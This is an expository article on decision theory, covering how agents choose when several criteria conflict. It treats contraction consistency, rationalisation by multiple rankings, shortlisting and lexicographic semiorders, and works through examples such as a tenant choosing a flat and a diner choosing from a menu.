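# Choosing by Several Criteria: Decision Rules and How They Change with Experience

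## What does it mean to choose by several rankings?

Decision theorists, economists and psychologists study how an agent, such as a person, firm or committee, picks one of several options. The agent often ranks the options by more than one criterion. A tenant may rank flats by rent, size and journey to work, and must choose one even though the three rankings rarely put the same flat first. The theory of choice by several rankings studies the rules for reaching one decision from conflicting rankings, and how those rules change as the agent gains experience.

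A person's rankings can conflict over more than rent and floor space. In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen proposed that describing one person accurately requires three rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes them: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments, which may require her to act against even this wider self-interest.

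Standard economic theory starts with a single ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) describes a rational individual as someone who has one preference relation over everything she might face, knows what is available, and chooses the best of it. The preference can have any content, so a person who always takes the option that hurts her most is rational in this sense. However, a rational individual's choices cannot be inconsistent with each other in a certain way, while the choices of an agent with several rankings easily can be.

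### Three flats and three rules

| Flat | Rent | Size (square metres) | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 960 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 1,020 | 60 | 20 |

The flats are the *alternatives*. A *menu* is the set of alternatives open to the tenant on one occasion, so if somebody else rents B, her menu shrinks to A and C. Rent, size and commute are her *criteria*, and each gives a *ranking*, an order from better to worse. The order is A, B, C by rent; C, B, A by size; and C, A, B by commute.

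A ranking compares every pair of alternatives. Some models use a looser notion, a *rationale*, which is any relation an agent uses to compare alternatives. It may leave some pairs uncompared or even contain cycles. Manzini and Mariotti's *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004) gives the example of an investor who can compare all portfolios by expected return but only some pairs by risk.

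A *choice rule* turns the rankings or rationales into a choice from any menu. Here are three that the tenant might use.

She might decide by rent alone. Then she takes A.

She might drop any flat that costs at least 100 more than another one on the menu, then take the largest of the rest. She drops C because it costs 120 more than A. She keeps B, which costs only 60 more than A, and chooses it because it is larger than A. Eliminating by one rationale and then choosing by another is called *shortlisting*. The cut-off of 100 depends on the rents themselves, not just their order, and the rationale it produces compares only one pair, A with C.

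Or she might go by the majority of her three rankings. C beats both A and B on size and commute, so she takes C.

Each flat won once although the flats and the rankings stayed the same, so knowing all of a person's rankings is not enough to tell what she will choose. Shvydun (2015), in *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions*, applies many more rules to a single set of eight rankings of four alternatives, a to d. Choosing the alternative ranked first most often gives a tie between a and d, with three first places each. Choosing the one ranked last least often gives c, which is never last. The Borda rule gives an alternative one point for every alternative below it in each ranking, and b wins with 15 points. Each of the four alternatives therefore wins or ties for first under one of these rules, none of which is obviously unreasonable.

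### When one ranking is enough

An observer usually sees an agent's choices and has to guess how the agent made them. A *choice function* lists, for every menu, the one alternative the agent takes. For the three flats, four menus contain more than one option.

| Menu | Rent alone | Shortlist by rent, then size | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B | A |
| A, C | A | A | C |
| B, C | B | C | C |
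| A, B, C | A | B | C |

In the middle column, the tenant takes B when all three flats are available. Oddly, if A leaves the market, even though she did not want it, she takes C over B, because only the comparison with A had ruled out C.

*Contraction consistency* forbids this. It requires that if the agent chooses an alternative from a menu, she also chooses it from every smaller menu that contains it. Formally, if c(S) is the choice from menu S, T is a subset of S, and c(S) is in T, then c(T) = c(S). Osborne and Rubinstein call this condition property α, and many economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives.

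Suppose the set of alternatives is finite and the observer knows the agent's choice from every menu. Then a single ranking accounts for all the choices, with the agent always taking the highest-ranked alternative available, if and only if the choice function satisfies contraction consistency. Osborne and Rubinstein prove both directions in a few lines.

One half is immediate, because if x ranks above everything else on a large menu, it also does so on any smaller menu that contains it.

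For the other half, we build the ranking from the agent's choices. Her choice from the full set goes first, her choice from the remainder goes second, and so on until nothing remains. For any menu T, let x be its highest-ranked member. When x was ranked, the agent chose it from the set containing x and everything ranked below it. T is a subset of that set and contains x, so by contraction consistency, she also chooses x from T.

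For the majority column, the construction gives the ranking C, A, B, which reproduces all four rows. For the shortlisting column, it gives B, A, C. This ranking predicts that the tenant will choose B from the menu of B and C, but the tenant chooses C. By the theorem, no other ranking will do better.

It matters that the observer knows the tenant's choice from *every* menu. Suppose he sees only the three pairs in the shortlisting column. No pair contains another pair, so her choices cannot violate the condition. Yet she takes B over A, A over C and C over B, and no ranking fits this cycle, which shortlisting can produce. The violation appears once he sees her choose from all three flats, because whichever one she takes loses to one of the others in a pair.

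The choice must also be the unique best. If ties were allowed and the agent only had to take *a* best alternative, a "ranking" that treats everything as equal would explain any behaviour. Ruling out ties makes the condition demanding. With three alternatives, only six of the 24 possible choice functions come from a ranking. With four, only 24 of 20,736 do.

Some people violate contraction consistency. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment with about 1,300 answers to each of two questions. The first offered camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels, and 52% chose B. The second added camera C, which was worse than B on both criteria, with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels. Only 2% chose C, but B's share rose to 68%. If everyone satisfied contraction consistency, each person who chose B from the three cameras would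 also choose it from the two, so B's share could not rise when C was added. Provided the people answering the two questions were alike, at least 16% violated the condition.

The usual argument that this is a fault is the money pump. The shortlisting tenant would pay a small fee to move from A to B, another to move from B to C, and a third to move from C back to A, and she would end up in her old flat with less money. Osborne and Rubinstein show that a manipulator can do something similar to anyone who violates contraction consistency. They also point out that this works only until the victim notices, and they leave the reader to decide how much the argument proves. It seems to prove rather little about a tenant who moves once every few years.

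### Different procedures, same choices

A *decision procedure* is the series of steps an agent carries out. It specifies what she looks at, in what order, and when she stops, none of which a choice function describes.

The flats already contain an example. The majority column follows the ranking C, A, B, which happens to be the order by commute. A tenant who weighs up all three criteria and a tenant who looks at nothing but the journey to work therefore make identical choices from all four menus. Other tenants can join them:

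- One takes the largest flat on the menu if it has more than 55 square metres, and otherwise the flat with the shortest commute. She takes C whenever she can get it and A when the menu is A and B.
- Another views the flats in the order B, A, C, takes the first with at least 55 square metres, and settles for the last one she saw if none is big enough. From A and B she sees B, then A, finds both too small and takes A. Whenever C is available she takes C.

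The first of these is a version of a procedure in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002). It uses two criteria, but a single ranking always reproduces its choices. That ranking puts the alternatives that pass the threshold on top, ordered by the first criterion, and the others below, ordered by the second. The viewing procedure is *satisficing*, choosing the first alternative that is good enough, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Osborne and Rubinstein show that as long as the viewing order stays fixed, a single ranking reproduces it too, with the satisfactory alternatives on top in viewing order and the unsatisfactory ones below in reverse order.

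So if a choice function passes the consistency test, the agent behaves *as if* she maximised one ranking. She may still have several criteria, and she may not be maximising anything. This matters in practice because procedures that agree on old menus can disagree on new ones. If we add a flat D with a rent of 1,100, 45 square metres and a 10-minute commute, the commuter now takes D, but the majority tenant stays with C, which beats D on rent and size.

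In a related result, *A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) shows that choosing by checklist, where a consumer goes through desirable properties one at a time, is nearly equivalent to maximising utility. Marketing researchers and psychologists had contrasted the two. Each yes-or-no property can double the number of classes the consumer tells apart, so twenty properties can separate just over a million, and a short checklist can produce a very detailed ranking.

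The ranking inferred from an agent's choices can also differ from what the agent wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who has a clear idea of what would make her happy but, through a mistake or a bad rule of thumb, always does what makes her least happy. Her choices always satisfy contraction consistency, but an observer who builds a ranking from them gets her real preferences in reverse order. In another of their examples, a decision maker receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one, candidate A's, without reading it. The observer concludes that she prefers candidate A, although she chose the file only because it was on top.

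Rubinstein and Salant want economists to record available information beyond menus and choices, such as the order in which the alternatives appeared. This would quickly identify the satisficing tenant, since a different viewing order can change what she takes, but it would not remove every ambiguity. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) deals with cases where the observer has already chosen a model, such as shortlisting, but several pairs of rationales explain the data equally well. These explanations sometimes conflict and sometimes differ only in harmless detail.

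### Expected utility

So far the tenant has known what she would get. Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice when she does not. It treats an uncertain option as a *lottery*, which Osborne and Rubinstein define as an assignment of probabilities, adding up to 1, to a set of possible prizes. The agent attaches a number, a utility, to each outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

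EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

She then takes the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with a utility of 5. If she leaves it at home, she has a 0.6 probability of getting wet (utility 0) and a 0.4 probability of walking dry and unencumbered (utility 10). Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take the umbrella.

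If the same three outcomes instead have utilities of 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, their order is unchanged. But leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the recommendation reverses. Expected utility therefore depends on how large the gaps between outcomes are, as well as on their order. The sizes of these gaps can be derived from the agent's preferences between lotteries if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

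Expected utility theory also assumes that the agent has already settled the conflict between her criteria. Being dry and being unencumbered are separate goods, and the utility of 5 already includes a trade-off between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that if utility has to cover pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health together, there may be no uniquely correct way to trade them off. Perhaps nothing settles whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, but giving each life a number forces an answer.

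### What experience can change

An agent who chooses differently after some experience may have changed her beliefs, her rankings or the rule that combines them. Expected utility theory separates these. The encyclopedia's companion article, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists a utility function and a probability function as separate components, which the formula joins. If the walker learns that the chance of rain is 0.4 and not 0.6, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home rises from 4 to 6, so she leaves it. Her beliefs have changed, but her rankings and her rule have not. Most economic models of learning are about changes in belief like this one.

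The tenant who goes by the majority of her rankings first chooses flat C. Suppose she then finds out that the journey from C really takes 45 minutes. C drops to last place on commute, and A now beats both other flats on rent and commute. Her belief about C has changed, so she chooses A instead.

Suppose instead that the 20 minutes were correct, but after a year of travelling she has come to enjoy long train rides. Her order by commute reverses to B, A, C. B beats A on size and commute and beats C on rent and commute, so she takes B. Her ranking changed even though she learned nothing new about the flats. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, ask whether decision theory can accommodate such changes, and how a person should choose today if she expects to want other things later.

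Or her beliefs and rankings stay the same, but after an expensive winter she decides to go by rent alone. She takes A because she has changed her rule. An agent may have a *repertoire* of decision procedures to choose from. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) makes a similar idea precise with a finite library of rules. Each rule yields one alternative on the menus where it applies and has no effect on the prediction for other menus.

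The corrected belief and the new rule each moved her from C to A, so someone who saw only the two leases could not tell which had happened.

Beliefs and rankings can also be hard to separate, because a ranking of flats by commute reflects facts as well as tastes. Osborne and Rubinstein retell an example from Luce and Raiffa (1957). A man in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered salmon or steak and orders salmon. When the waiter adds that there are also snails and frog's legs, both of which the man detests, he switches to steak. Taken at face value, his choices violate contraction consistency. But he likely reasoned that a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably also knows how to cook a steak, so he learned something from the longer menu about a dish he could already have ordered. If the observer treats a good steak and a poor steak as two alternatives, a single ranking explains both choices: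 good steak, salmon, poor steak, and then the dishes he detests.

Choices can switch between rankings while the decision rule stays the same. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) studies rules that assign each menu to one of two preferences, which then "owns" the decision. In one example, a child chooses from short menus and a parent chooses from long ones. The rule and both preferences stay fixed year after year, but the choices can still look inconsistent to anyone who expects a single ranking. The ordinary rational agent is the special case in which one preference owns every menu.

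## Can inconsistent choices be explained by switching between rankings?

Kalai and colleagues let any agent switch between any number of rankings, as the household in the last example switches between the child's and the parent's. A set of rankings is a *rationalisation by multiple rationales* of a choice function c if, for every menu A, at least one ranking in the set places c(A) above every other alternative in A. The agent behaves as if she had sorted all possible menus into groups and used one ranking for each group.

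If an agent's choices satisfy contraction consistency, a single ranking can explain them. For other agents, Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number of rankings that can explain the choices, and they consider the explanation less meaningful as that number grows.

### Two agents who need two rankings

Explaining the choices of Luce and Raiffa's diner requires two rankings. In the version that Kalai and colleagues use, he orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs.

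| Menu | Order | Ranking in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | Chicken | Chicken, steak, frog's legs |
| Chicken, frog's legs | Chicken | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| Steak, frog's legs | Steak | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| All three | Steak | Steak, chicken, frog's legs |

No single ranking fits his choices, because he takes steak from the full menu but not from the menu of chicken and steak. The two rankings match the story about his reasons. The presence or absence of frog's legs works like a state of the world that determines which ranking he uses, and he then picks the highest-ranked dish available.

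Kalai and colleagues also describe a person who wants to be as moral as possible unless it requires too much sacrifice. She finds the alternative with the highest moral value u. If its selfish value v is above some minimum v\*, she takes it. Otherwise she ignores morality and takes the alternative with the highest v.

Suppose a donor can give a charity 0, 50 or 500, larger gifts are more moral, and she won't give more than 100. From a menu of 0 and 50, she gives 50. When 500 is added, the most moral option costs too much, so she gives nothing. This violates contraction consistency, because she chooses 0 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Two rankings can reproduce her choices if she ranks the largest gift first on the menu of 0 and 50 and the smallest gift first on the other three menus.

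This procedure has a "twin" in which the agent tests the moral value u instead of the selfish value v. For example, an agent who thinks small gifts are pointless might give the largest amount on the menu if it is over 100, and otherwise as little as possible. Her choices follow a single ranking: 500, then 0, then 50. The choices of the tenant who took the largest flat if it had more than 55 square metres, and otherwise the one with the shortest commute, also follow a single ranking.

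The twin needs only one ranking because her test and her goal use the same measure. If any gift on the menu passes the test, the largest one passes too, so she never gives up an acceptable gift because a larger one is available. The original agent does this when 500 is added to the menu and she stops giving 50.

### How many rankings can it take?

Other procedures need more than two rankings. For example, a recruiting officer might take the best candidate from whichever academic field has the most applicants. Kalai and colleagues show that to explain his choices, we need one ranking for each field, with that field's candidates moved to the top of his overall order.

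Switching between N rankings can always explain an agent's choices among N alternatives. If each alternative is at the top of one ranking, then whatever the agent chooses, the ranking with that alternative on top explains the choice after the fact. Even N − 1 rankings are enough.

With N alternatives, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain the agent's choice from every menu. Let b be an alternative she does not choose from the full menu. For each other alternative a, one ranking puts a first, b second and the rest in any order. If she chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a first explains her choice. If she chooses b, the menu cannot be the full one, so some alternative x is missing from it. In the ranking with x first and b second, b is then the best alternative available.

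We can apply the proof to the tenant who shortlists by rent and then chooses by size. She takes B from all three flats, so we let b be A. This gives the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B, which together reproduce all four of her choices. But C, A, B is the order by commute, which she never considered, and B, A, C is the reverse of that order. Three other pairs of rankings also work. Every pair needs a ranking with B on top, because she takes B from the full menu, and none of her three criteria puts B on top. The rankings in such an explanation may therefore have nothing to do with what the agent cares about.

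Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, the share of choice functions that can be explained by fewer than N − 1 rankings goes to zero.

1. We can assume that each ranking has a different alternative on top. If two rankings share a top alternative, move it to the bottom of one of them. The other still explains every choice of that alternative, and the altered ranking still explains its remaining choices.
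2. At least two alternatives, a and b, are then on top of no ranking. Label them so that at most half of the rankings put a above b, and let T be the set of alternatives on top of those rankings.
3. The agent can never choose a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T. In the rankings that put a above b, something in T beats a. In the others, b beats a.
4. At least 2^((N−2)/2) menus are of this kind. An agent who chose at random would avoid a on any one of them with probability at most 1 − 1/N.

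There are fewer than N² × 2^N ways to pick a, b and T, so the share of choice functions that N − 2 rankings can explain is at most

N² × 2^N × (1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2)).

The last exponent grows exponentially, so the final factor shrinks much faster than the others grow. With 20 alternatives, the bound is already below 0.2%.

Some set of rankings can explain any agent's choices, even random ones, so the existence of such a set is not informative. Random choices among N alternatives usually require N − 1 rankings, only one fewer than the number that works trivially. But if two rankings explain someone's choices from every menu that can be formed from 20 alternatives, she is very unlikely to be choosing at random. With three alternatives, two rankings can explain any behaviour, so we learn nothing about the diner from the fact that two rankings explain her choices.

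### Second best and middle

Some orderly procedures also need many rankings to explain them. Suppose a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Kalai and colleagues prove that the smallest number of rankings that can explain the guest's choices from N slices is the logarithm of N to base 2, rounded up.

For four slices, numbered from 1 (the largest) to 4, she needs two rankings. The rankings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2 explain her choice from every menu. If only slices 1 and 2 are available, she takes 2, which comes first in the ranking 2, 1, 4, 3. If only 1 and 4 are available, she takes 4, which comes before 1 in the ranking 3, 4, 1, 2.

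The general construction works by doubling the number of slices. Suppose n rankings are enough for some number of slices. For twice as many, we can split the slices into two equal groups, with the larger slices in one and the smaller slices in the other.

- If a menu has two or more slices from the larger half, the second-largest slice is one of them. If it has none, every slice comes from the smaller half. The n rankings cover both cases if we stack each ranking of the larger half on top of a ranking of the smaller half.
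- If a menu has exactly one slice from the larger half, the guest takes the biggest slice from the smaller half. One new ranking covers all these menus: the smaller half in order of size, followed by the larger half.

Each doubling therefore costs one more ranking, so eight slices need three and a wine list of 1,000 bottles needs ten.

Kalai and colleagues show that fewer rankings are not enough by looking at which rankings put each slice above the smallest one. No slice can be above the smallest in every ranking, because the guest takes the smallest when only one other is offered. After some rearranging, each slice must also be above the smallest in a different combination of rankings, or no ranking would explain her choice from certain menus of three. With n rankings there are only 2^n − 1 such combinations, so there can be at most 2^n slices, including the smallest.

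Few people would describe the guest this way. Sen, who used a similar example in 1993, suggested that the guest does not want to look greedy. Daniel McFadden, another economist, noted that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine in restaurants, perhaps because they think the cheapest is undrinkable. In both cases, one extra consideration explains the behaviour better than ten rankings. Kalai and colleagues agree, and point out that their method uses only the choices and no information about what the alternatives are.

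Choosing the median is harder to explain this way. Suppose a voter orders N candidates from left to right and picks the middle one from every menu with an odd number of candidates. Explaining her choices takes more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1. For 10,000 candidates, that means more than 9,400 rankings, close to the maximum for any behaviour. For 100 candidates, the bounds only place the number between 41 and 91.

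The voter's rule is simple, so something is wrong with explaining it as switching between rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that she has two opposed rationales, one favoring the left and one favoring the right, and balances them in every choice. Switching allows only one ranking per menu, so it describes a compromise poorly.

### Finding the smallest set

Even when a few rankings could explain someone's choices, an observer may struggle to find them. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, study how hard it is to tell whether K rankings can explain a given set of choices. If the choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus, the problem is NP-complete. The observer can quickly check whether proposed rankings explain the choices, but nobody knows a method that finds such rankings quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt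 that such a method exists.

Their proof starts from the problem of dividing the points of a network into as few groups as possible so that all the points in each group are linked to each other, which is known to be NP-complete. They turn each point into a menu from which the agent chooses that point and rejects, among others, every point not linked to it. If two points are not linked, each is rejected on the other's menu, so a single ranking would have to put each above the other. Their menus therefore need different rankings, just as the points need different groups. A fast way to find the fewest rankings would also solve the network problem quickly.

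The task is easier if the observer knows what the person chose from every menu. A simple search through all possible sets of rankings then takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial in the amount of data but much more slowly than an exponential. However, this is partly because running time is measured relative to the amount of data, which is very large. Twenty alternatives form over a million menus, too many to observe in practice. Apesteguia and Ballester find that the problem is also tractable for an agent who uses shortlisting.

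### What selects the ranking?

In the dinner example, the diner learns something about the kitchen from the menu, and this determines which ranking the diner uses. But the general model contains no explicit structural link between menus and rankings and allows any ranking that fits the choice, as Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by pluralist ballots*.

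Something outside the menu may also trigger a ranking. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a *frame* f to each menu A. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice, such as the order of names on a ballot or a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. In one class of models, which they call Salient Consideration functions, each frame triggers one ranking. For example, a person biased towards the default option adds a bonus to its utility, so each possible default gives her a different ranking.

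This predicts that the agent's choices satisfy contraction consistency while the frame stays the same, which an observer can test. Salant and Rubinstein give an example of a shopper whose choices violate it. She has time to consider only two products. She notices x first, then y, then z, but she likes z best and x least. When all three are available, she considers x and y and takes y. If x sells out, she considers y and z and takes z. The frame, her limit of two products, has not changed, so switching between rankings cannot explain her choices.

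The test works only if the observer knows the frame. Suppose a person ranks x above y and y above z, and takes the best available alternative when she is in a good mood and the worst when she is in a bad one. An observer who knows her mood finds two opposite rankings. An observer who ignores it finds that she never takes y when all three are available, but sometimes takes y over x and sometimes y over z when offered only those two. No single relation explains this, even an incomplete one, because it would have to put x or z above y to explain the first finding, and her choices from pairs rule out both. Salant and Rubinstein show that the model can explain any pattern of choices if frames are unobservable and there are no other restrictions.

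A person may also have views about which ranking she *should* use. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) represents these views with *meta-rankings*, or rankings of rankings. He complains that economists expect one ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what she should do, and describe what she actually does (passage reprinted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

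Sen illustrates the problem with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when he answers "the smaller one, of course", the second replies that he has no reason to complain. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of *sympathy*, because the other's pleasure pleases him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have acted out of *commitment*, taking the small apple because he thought it right, although he wanted the large one. One of his rankings describes what he wants, and another describes what he would do.

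Three alternatives have six possible rankings, and a meta-ranking puts these in order. The charity donor might think it best to act on the ranking 500, 50, 0, less good to act on 50, 0, 500, and worst to act on 0, 50, 500. She can then judge one way of acting as more moral than another without demanding the most moral one. But her meta-ranking does not determine which ranking she acts on. She may sincerely believe that generosity is best and still give nothing when the charity asks for 500. To predict her choices, an observer also needs to know when she lives up to her own standards. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2024) addresses the observer's problem with versions of the revealed-preference axiom that fit Sen's critique and do not assume consistent utility maximisation.

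### Does switching explain too much?

If any ranking may apply to any menu, no behaviour could contradict the model. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. They write that the dinner explanation is appealing partly because the switching rule is simple, with one ranking for menus that include frog's legs and another for all others. They call for research on "structured" explanations of this kind.

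A restaurant with four dishes, including frog's legs, shows how much such a rule excludes. A single ranking accounts for only 24 of the 20,736 possible choice functions, while three rankings with unrestricted switching account for all of them. If the diner must use one ranking whenever frog's legs are on the menu and one, possibly the same, whenever they are not, only 96 remain, because there are six possible patterns of choice without frog's legs and 16 with them. Even if any of the four dishes could be the trigger, at most 384 would fit. The structured model therefore rules out more than 98% of choice functions, though it still allows the diner to violate contraction consistency.

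Another way to restore some content is to apply *all* the rankings to every menu. Alcantud and colleagues discuss Mrs. Watson, who is renting a film for her two children. From best to worst, Alice ranks the films y, z, x and Tom ranks them x, y, z. Mrs. Watson flips a coin between the films that are best for at least one child, so she never has to decide whose ranking counts on which menu. If all three films are available, she flips between x and y. If only x and z are available, she flips between them. If only y and z are available, she takes y, because both children prefer it.

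*Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart, 2020) sets out two conditions that rules like hers imply. The alternatives the agent is willing to take must satisfy contraction consistency, now applied to each of them separately. They must also satisfy Aizerman's axiom, which says that removing only alternatives she was unwilling to take does not make her willing to take anything new. If both conditions hold, some set of rankings explains what she is willing to take. To check them, an observer has to know every film Mrs. Watson would be willing to rent, but on any one evening he sees only the film she brings home.

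Describing the alternatives more fully is sometimes better than adding rankings. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that an observer who knows the guest worries about looking greedy should include this in the description of each slice, even if a few rankings would fit her choices. But such descriptions also need limits, because if steak from a short menu and steak from a long menu always count as different dishes, one ranking fits anything the diner does. The frog's legs are a good reason to treat the two steaks differently because that explanation also implies that the diner would order steak from the short menu if a friend told him beforehand that the kitchen was excellent.

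## What happens when criteria are applied one after another?

The tenant who shortlists by rent and then chooses by size applies the same two criteria in the same order to every menu. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), study which choices such a rule can produce and how an observer can test for it.

Her first rationale removes C whenever A is on the menu, because C costs over 100 more. Her second picks the largest flat left. From pairs, she therefore chooses B over A, A over C and C over B, which is the cycle we have already seen. From all three flats she chooses B, which breaks contraction consistency.

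To define the rule in general, let max(S; P) be the set of alternatives in menu S that no other member of S beats according to rationale P. A choice function c is a *rational shortlist method* if there are two rationales, P1 and P2, such that for every menu S

{c(S)} = max(max(S; P1); P2).

If x beats y under a rationale, y must not beat x under the same rationale. The order of the rationales matters. If the tenant compared sizes first, that comparison would always leave only one flat, and she would follow the ranking C, B, A. Shortlisting differs from maximising one ranking only when the first rationale leaves some pairs uncompared.

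Manzini and Mariotti give the example of an arbitrator who has to choose among three allocations, a, b and c. He first discards any allocation if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Then he picks the fairest of the rest. Suppose c improves on a in this way, in the other two pairs neither allocation improves on the other, and a is fairer than b, which is fairer than c. When he is offered two allocations at a time, he picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. His choices form a cycle like the tenant's, though few people would call him confused.

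### Two conditions for shortlisting

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function is a rational shortlist method if and only if it satisfies two conditions.

*Expansion* requires that an alternative chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the combined menu:

If c(S) = c(T) = x, then c(S ∪ T) = x.

*Weak WARP* is a relaxed version of the weak axiom of revealed preference. The original axiom says that an agent who ever chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. The relaxed version allows some reversals:

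If x and y are in S, S ⊆ T, and c({x, y}) = c(T) = x, then c(S) ≠ y.

For example, suppose a diner picks steak when the menu has only steak and fish, and still picks steak when the menu adds a long list of pizzas. Then he must not pick fish when the menu adds only some of those pizzas. Adding dishes may give him a reason to reject steak, but any reason he could find in the shorter menu would also be in the longest one, where he still picks steak.

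Anyone who shortlists satisfies both conditions. For Expansion, suppose she chooses x from menu S and from menu T. Nothing in either menu removes x in the first round, so x also survives the first round on the combined menu. Any other option that survives that round also survives the first round on S or T, where it failed to beat x in the second round. She therefore chooses x from the combined menu too.

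For Weak WARP, suppose she takes x over y because of the first rationale. Then y is eliminated whenever x is present. Now suppose she takes x over y because of the second rationale. She chooses x from T, so nothing in T removes x in the first round. Nothing in the smaller menu S can remove it then either, so x is still there in the second round to remove y.

The converse is more surprising, because it requires us to find two rationales for any agent who satisfies the conditions.

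1. Let x beat y in the first rationale if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Let x beat y in the second if she chooses x from the pair.
2. Take any menu S and let x be her choice from it. Then x survives the first round, because she chose it with everything else in S available.
3. Suppose some z in S beats x in a pair. If z also survived the first round, then for every other y in S, she would choose z from some menu containing both y and z. By Expansion, she would choose z from all these menus combined, which include everything in S. Weak WARP would then forbid her to choose x from S. But she does choose x, so z cannot survive the first round.
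4. Every rival that is left loses to x in a pair, so the second round leaves only x.

For the tenant, this construction gives a first rationale in which B beats A and A beats C, and a second that is the whole cycle. Together they reproduce her four choices. However, her actual first rationale compares only A with C, and her second is an ordinary ranking by size.

### What shortlisting rules out

Three alternatives allow 24 choice functions. In six of them, the alternative chosen from the full menu also wins both its pairs, and a single ranking fits. In another six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, and shortlisting fits no matter which alternative the agent takes from the full menu. In the remaining twelve, one alternative wins both its pairs but the agent takes something else from the full menu. This violates Expansion, so shortlisting excludes these twelve, half of the total. Two rankings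 exclude none if the agent can switch between them without restriction.

The excluded cases include the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If there are three slices, she chooses the smallest when offered it with just one of the others, but the middle one when offered all three.

Shortlisting also doesn't easily explain the camera experiment. Suppose someone takes camera A over B, but switches to B when C is added. C is worse than B on both criteria, so she presumably takes B over C. If she also takes A over C, then A wins both its pairs, and by Expansion she should take A from all three. Shortlisting can therefore explain the switch only if she would take C over A, which would be odd, since she prefers A to B and B is better than C on both criteria.

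The two conditions assume that the agent chooses exactly one alternative from each menu. In *Sequential rationalization of multivalued choice*, García-Sanz and Alcantud (2015) let her find several acceptable. Everyone who applies two criteria in sequence still satisfies generalised versions of both conditions, but some other agents now satisfy them too. Call an alternative dominated if the agent never chooses it when a certain other alternative is available. The generalised conditions are sufficient if we consider only agents whose choices stay the same when a dominated alternative is removed from a menu that contains that other alternative.

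### Adding more rationales

An agent can also eliminate alternatives in three or more rounds, which allows new patterns. Suppose she takes x over z. When w joins them she takes z, and when y joins as well she goes back to x. This violates Weak WARP, so two rationales cannot explain it. These three can:

1. y beats w, y beats z, and x beats y.
2. w beats x, and z beats w.
3. x beats z.

From the menu of w, x and z, the first rationale removes nothing and the second removes x and w, leaving z. When y is added, the first rationale removes everything except x.

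But no number of rationales can explain the guest's behaviour. If the agent chooses x over each rival in pairwise choices, then the first rationale that separates x from any given rival must favour x. No round can eliminate x, and some round eliminates each rival, so the agent chooses x from the full menu.

Manzini and Mariotti also prove that every violation of contraction consistency involves either a cycle in choices from pairs or a menu where one alternative beats each of the others in pairs but is not chosen. The second cannot happen when an agent eliminates alternatives by a fixed sequence of rationales, so such an agent violates contraction consistency if and only if her choices from pairs contain a cycle. If people never chose in cycles, a single ranking would explain every choice that these rules explain.

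### Ignoring small differences

A strict lexicographic rule can sacrifice a lot on one criterion for a tiny gain on a higher-ranked one. For example, a tenant who puts rent first and looks at size only to break ties would give up a second bedroom to save one euro a month.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a more sensible version. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, he takes the brighter one. Otherwise he takes the more experienced one. Now suppose three applicants have the following scores:

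| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 110 | 6 |
| y | 112 | 4 |
| z | 114 | 2 |

The chooser takes x over y and y over z on experience, because the differences in intelligence within those pairs are negligible. Between x and z, those two differences add up to one large enough to matter, so the chooser takes z over x on intelligence.

Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. The agent has a list of scoring functions f1, …, fn and a threshold σ. She finds the first function on which x and y differ by more than σ and chooses the option that scores higher on it. One threshold is enough for all the functions because we can rescale each one.

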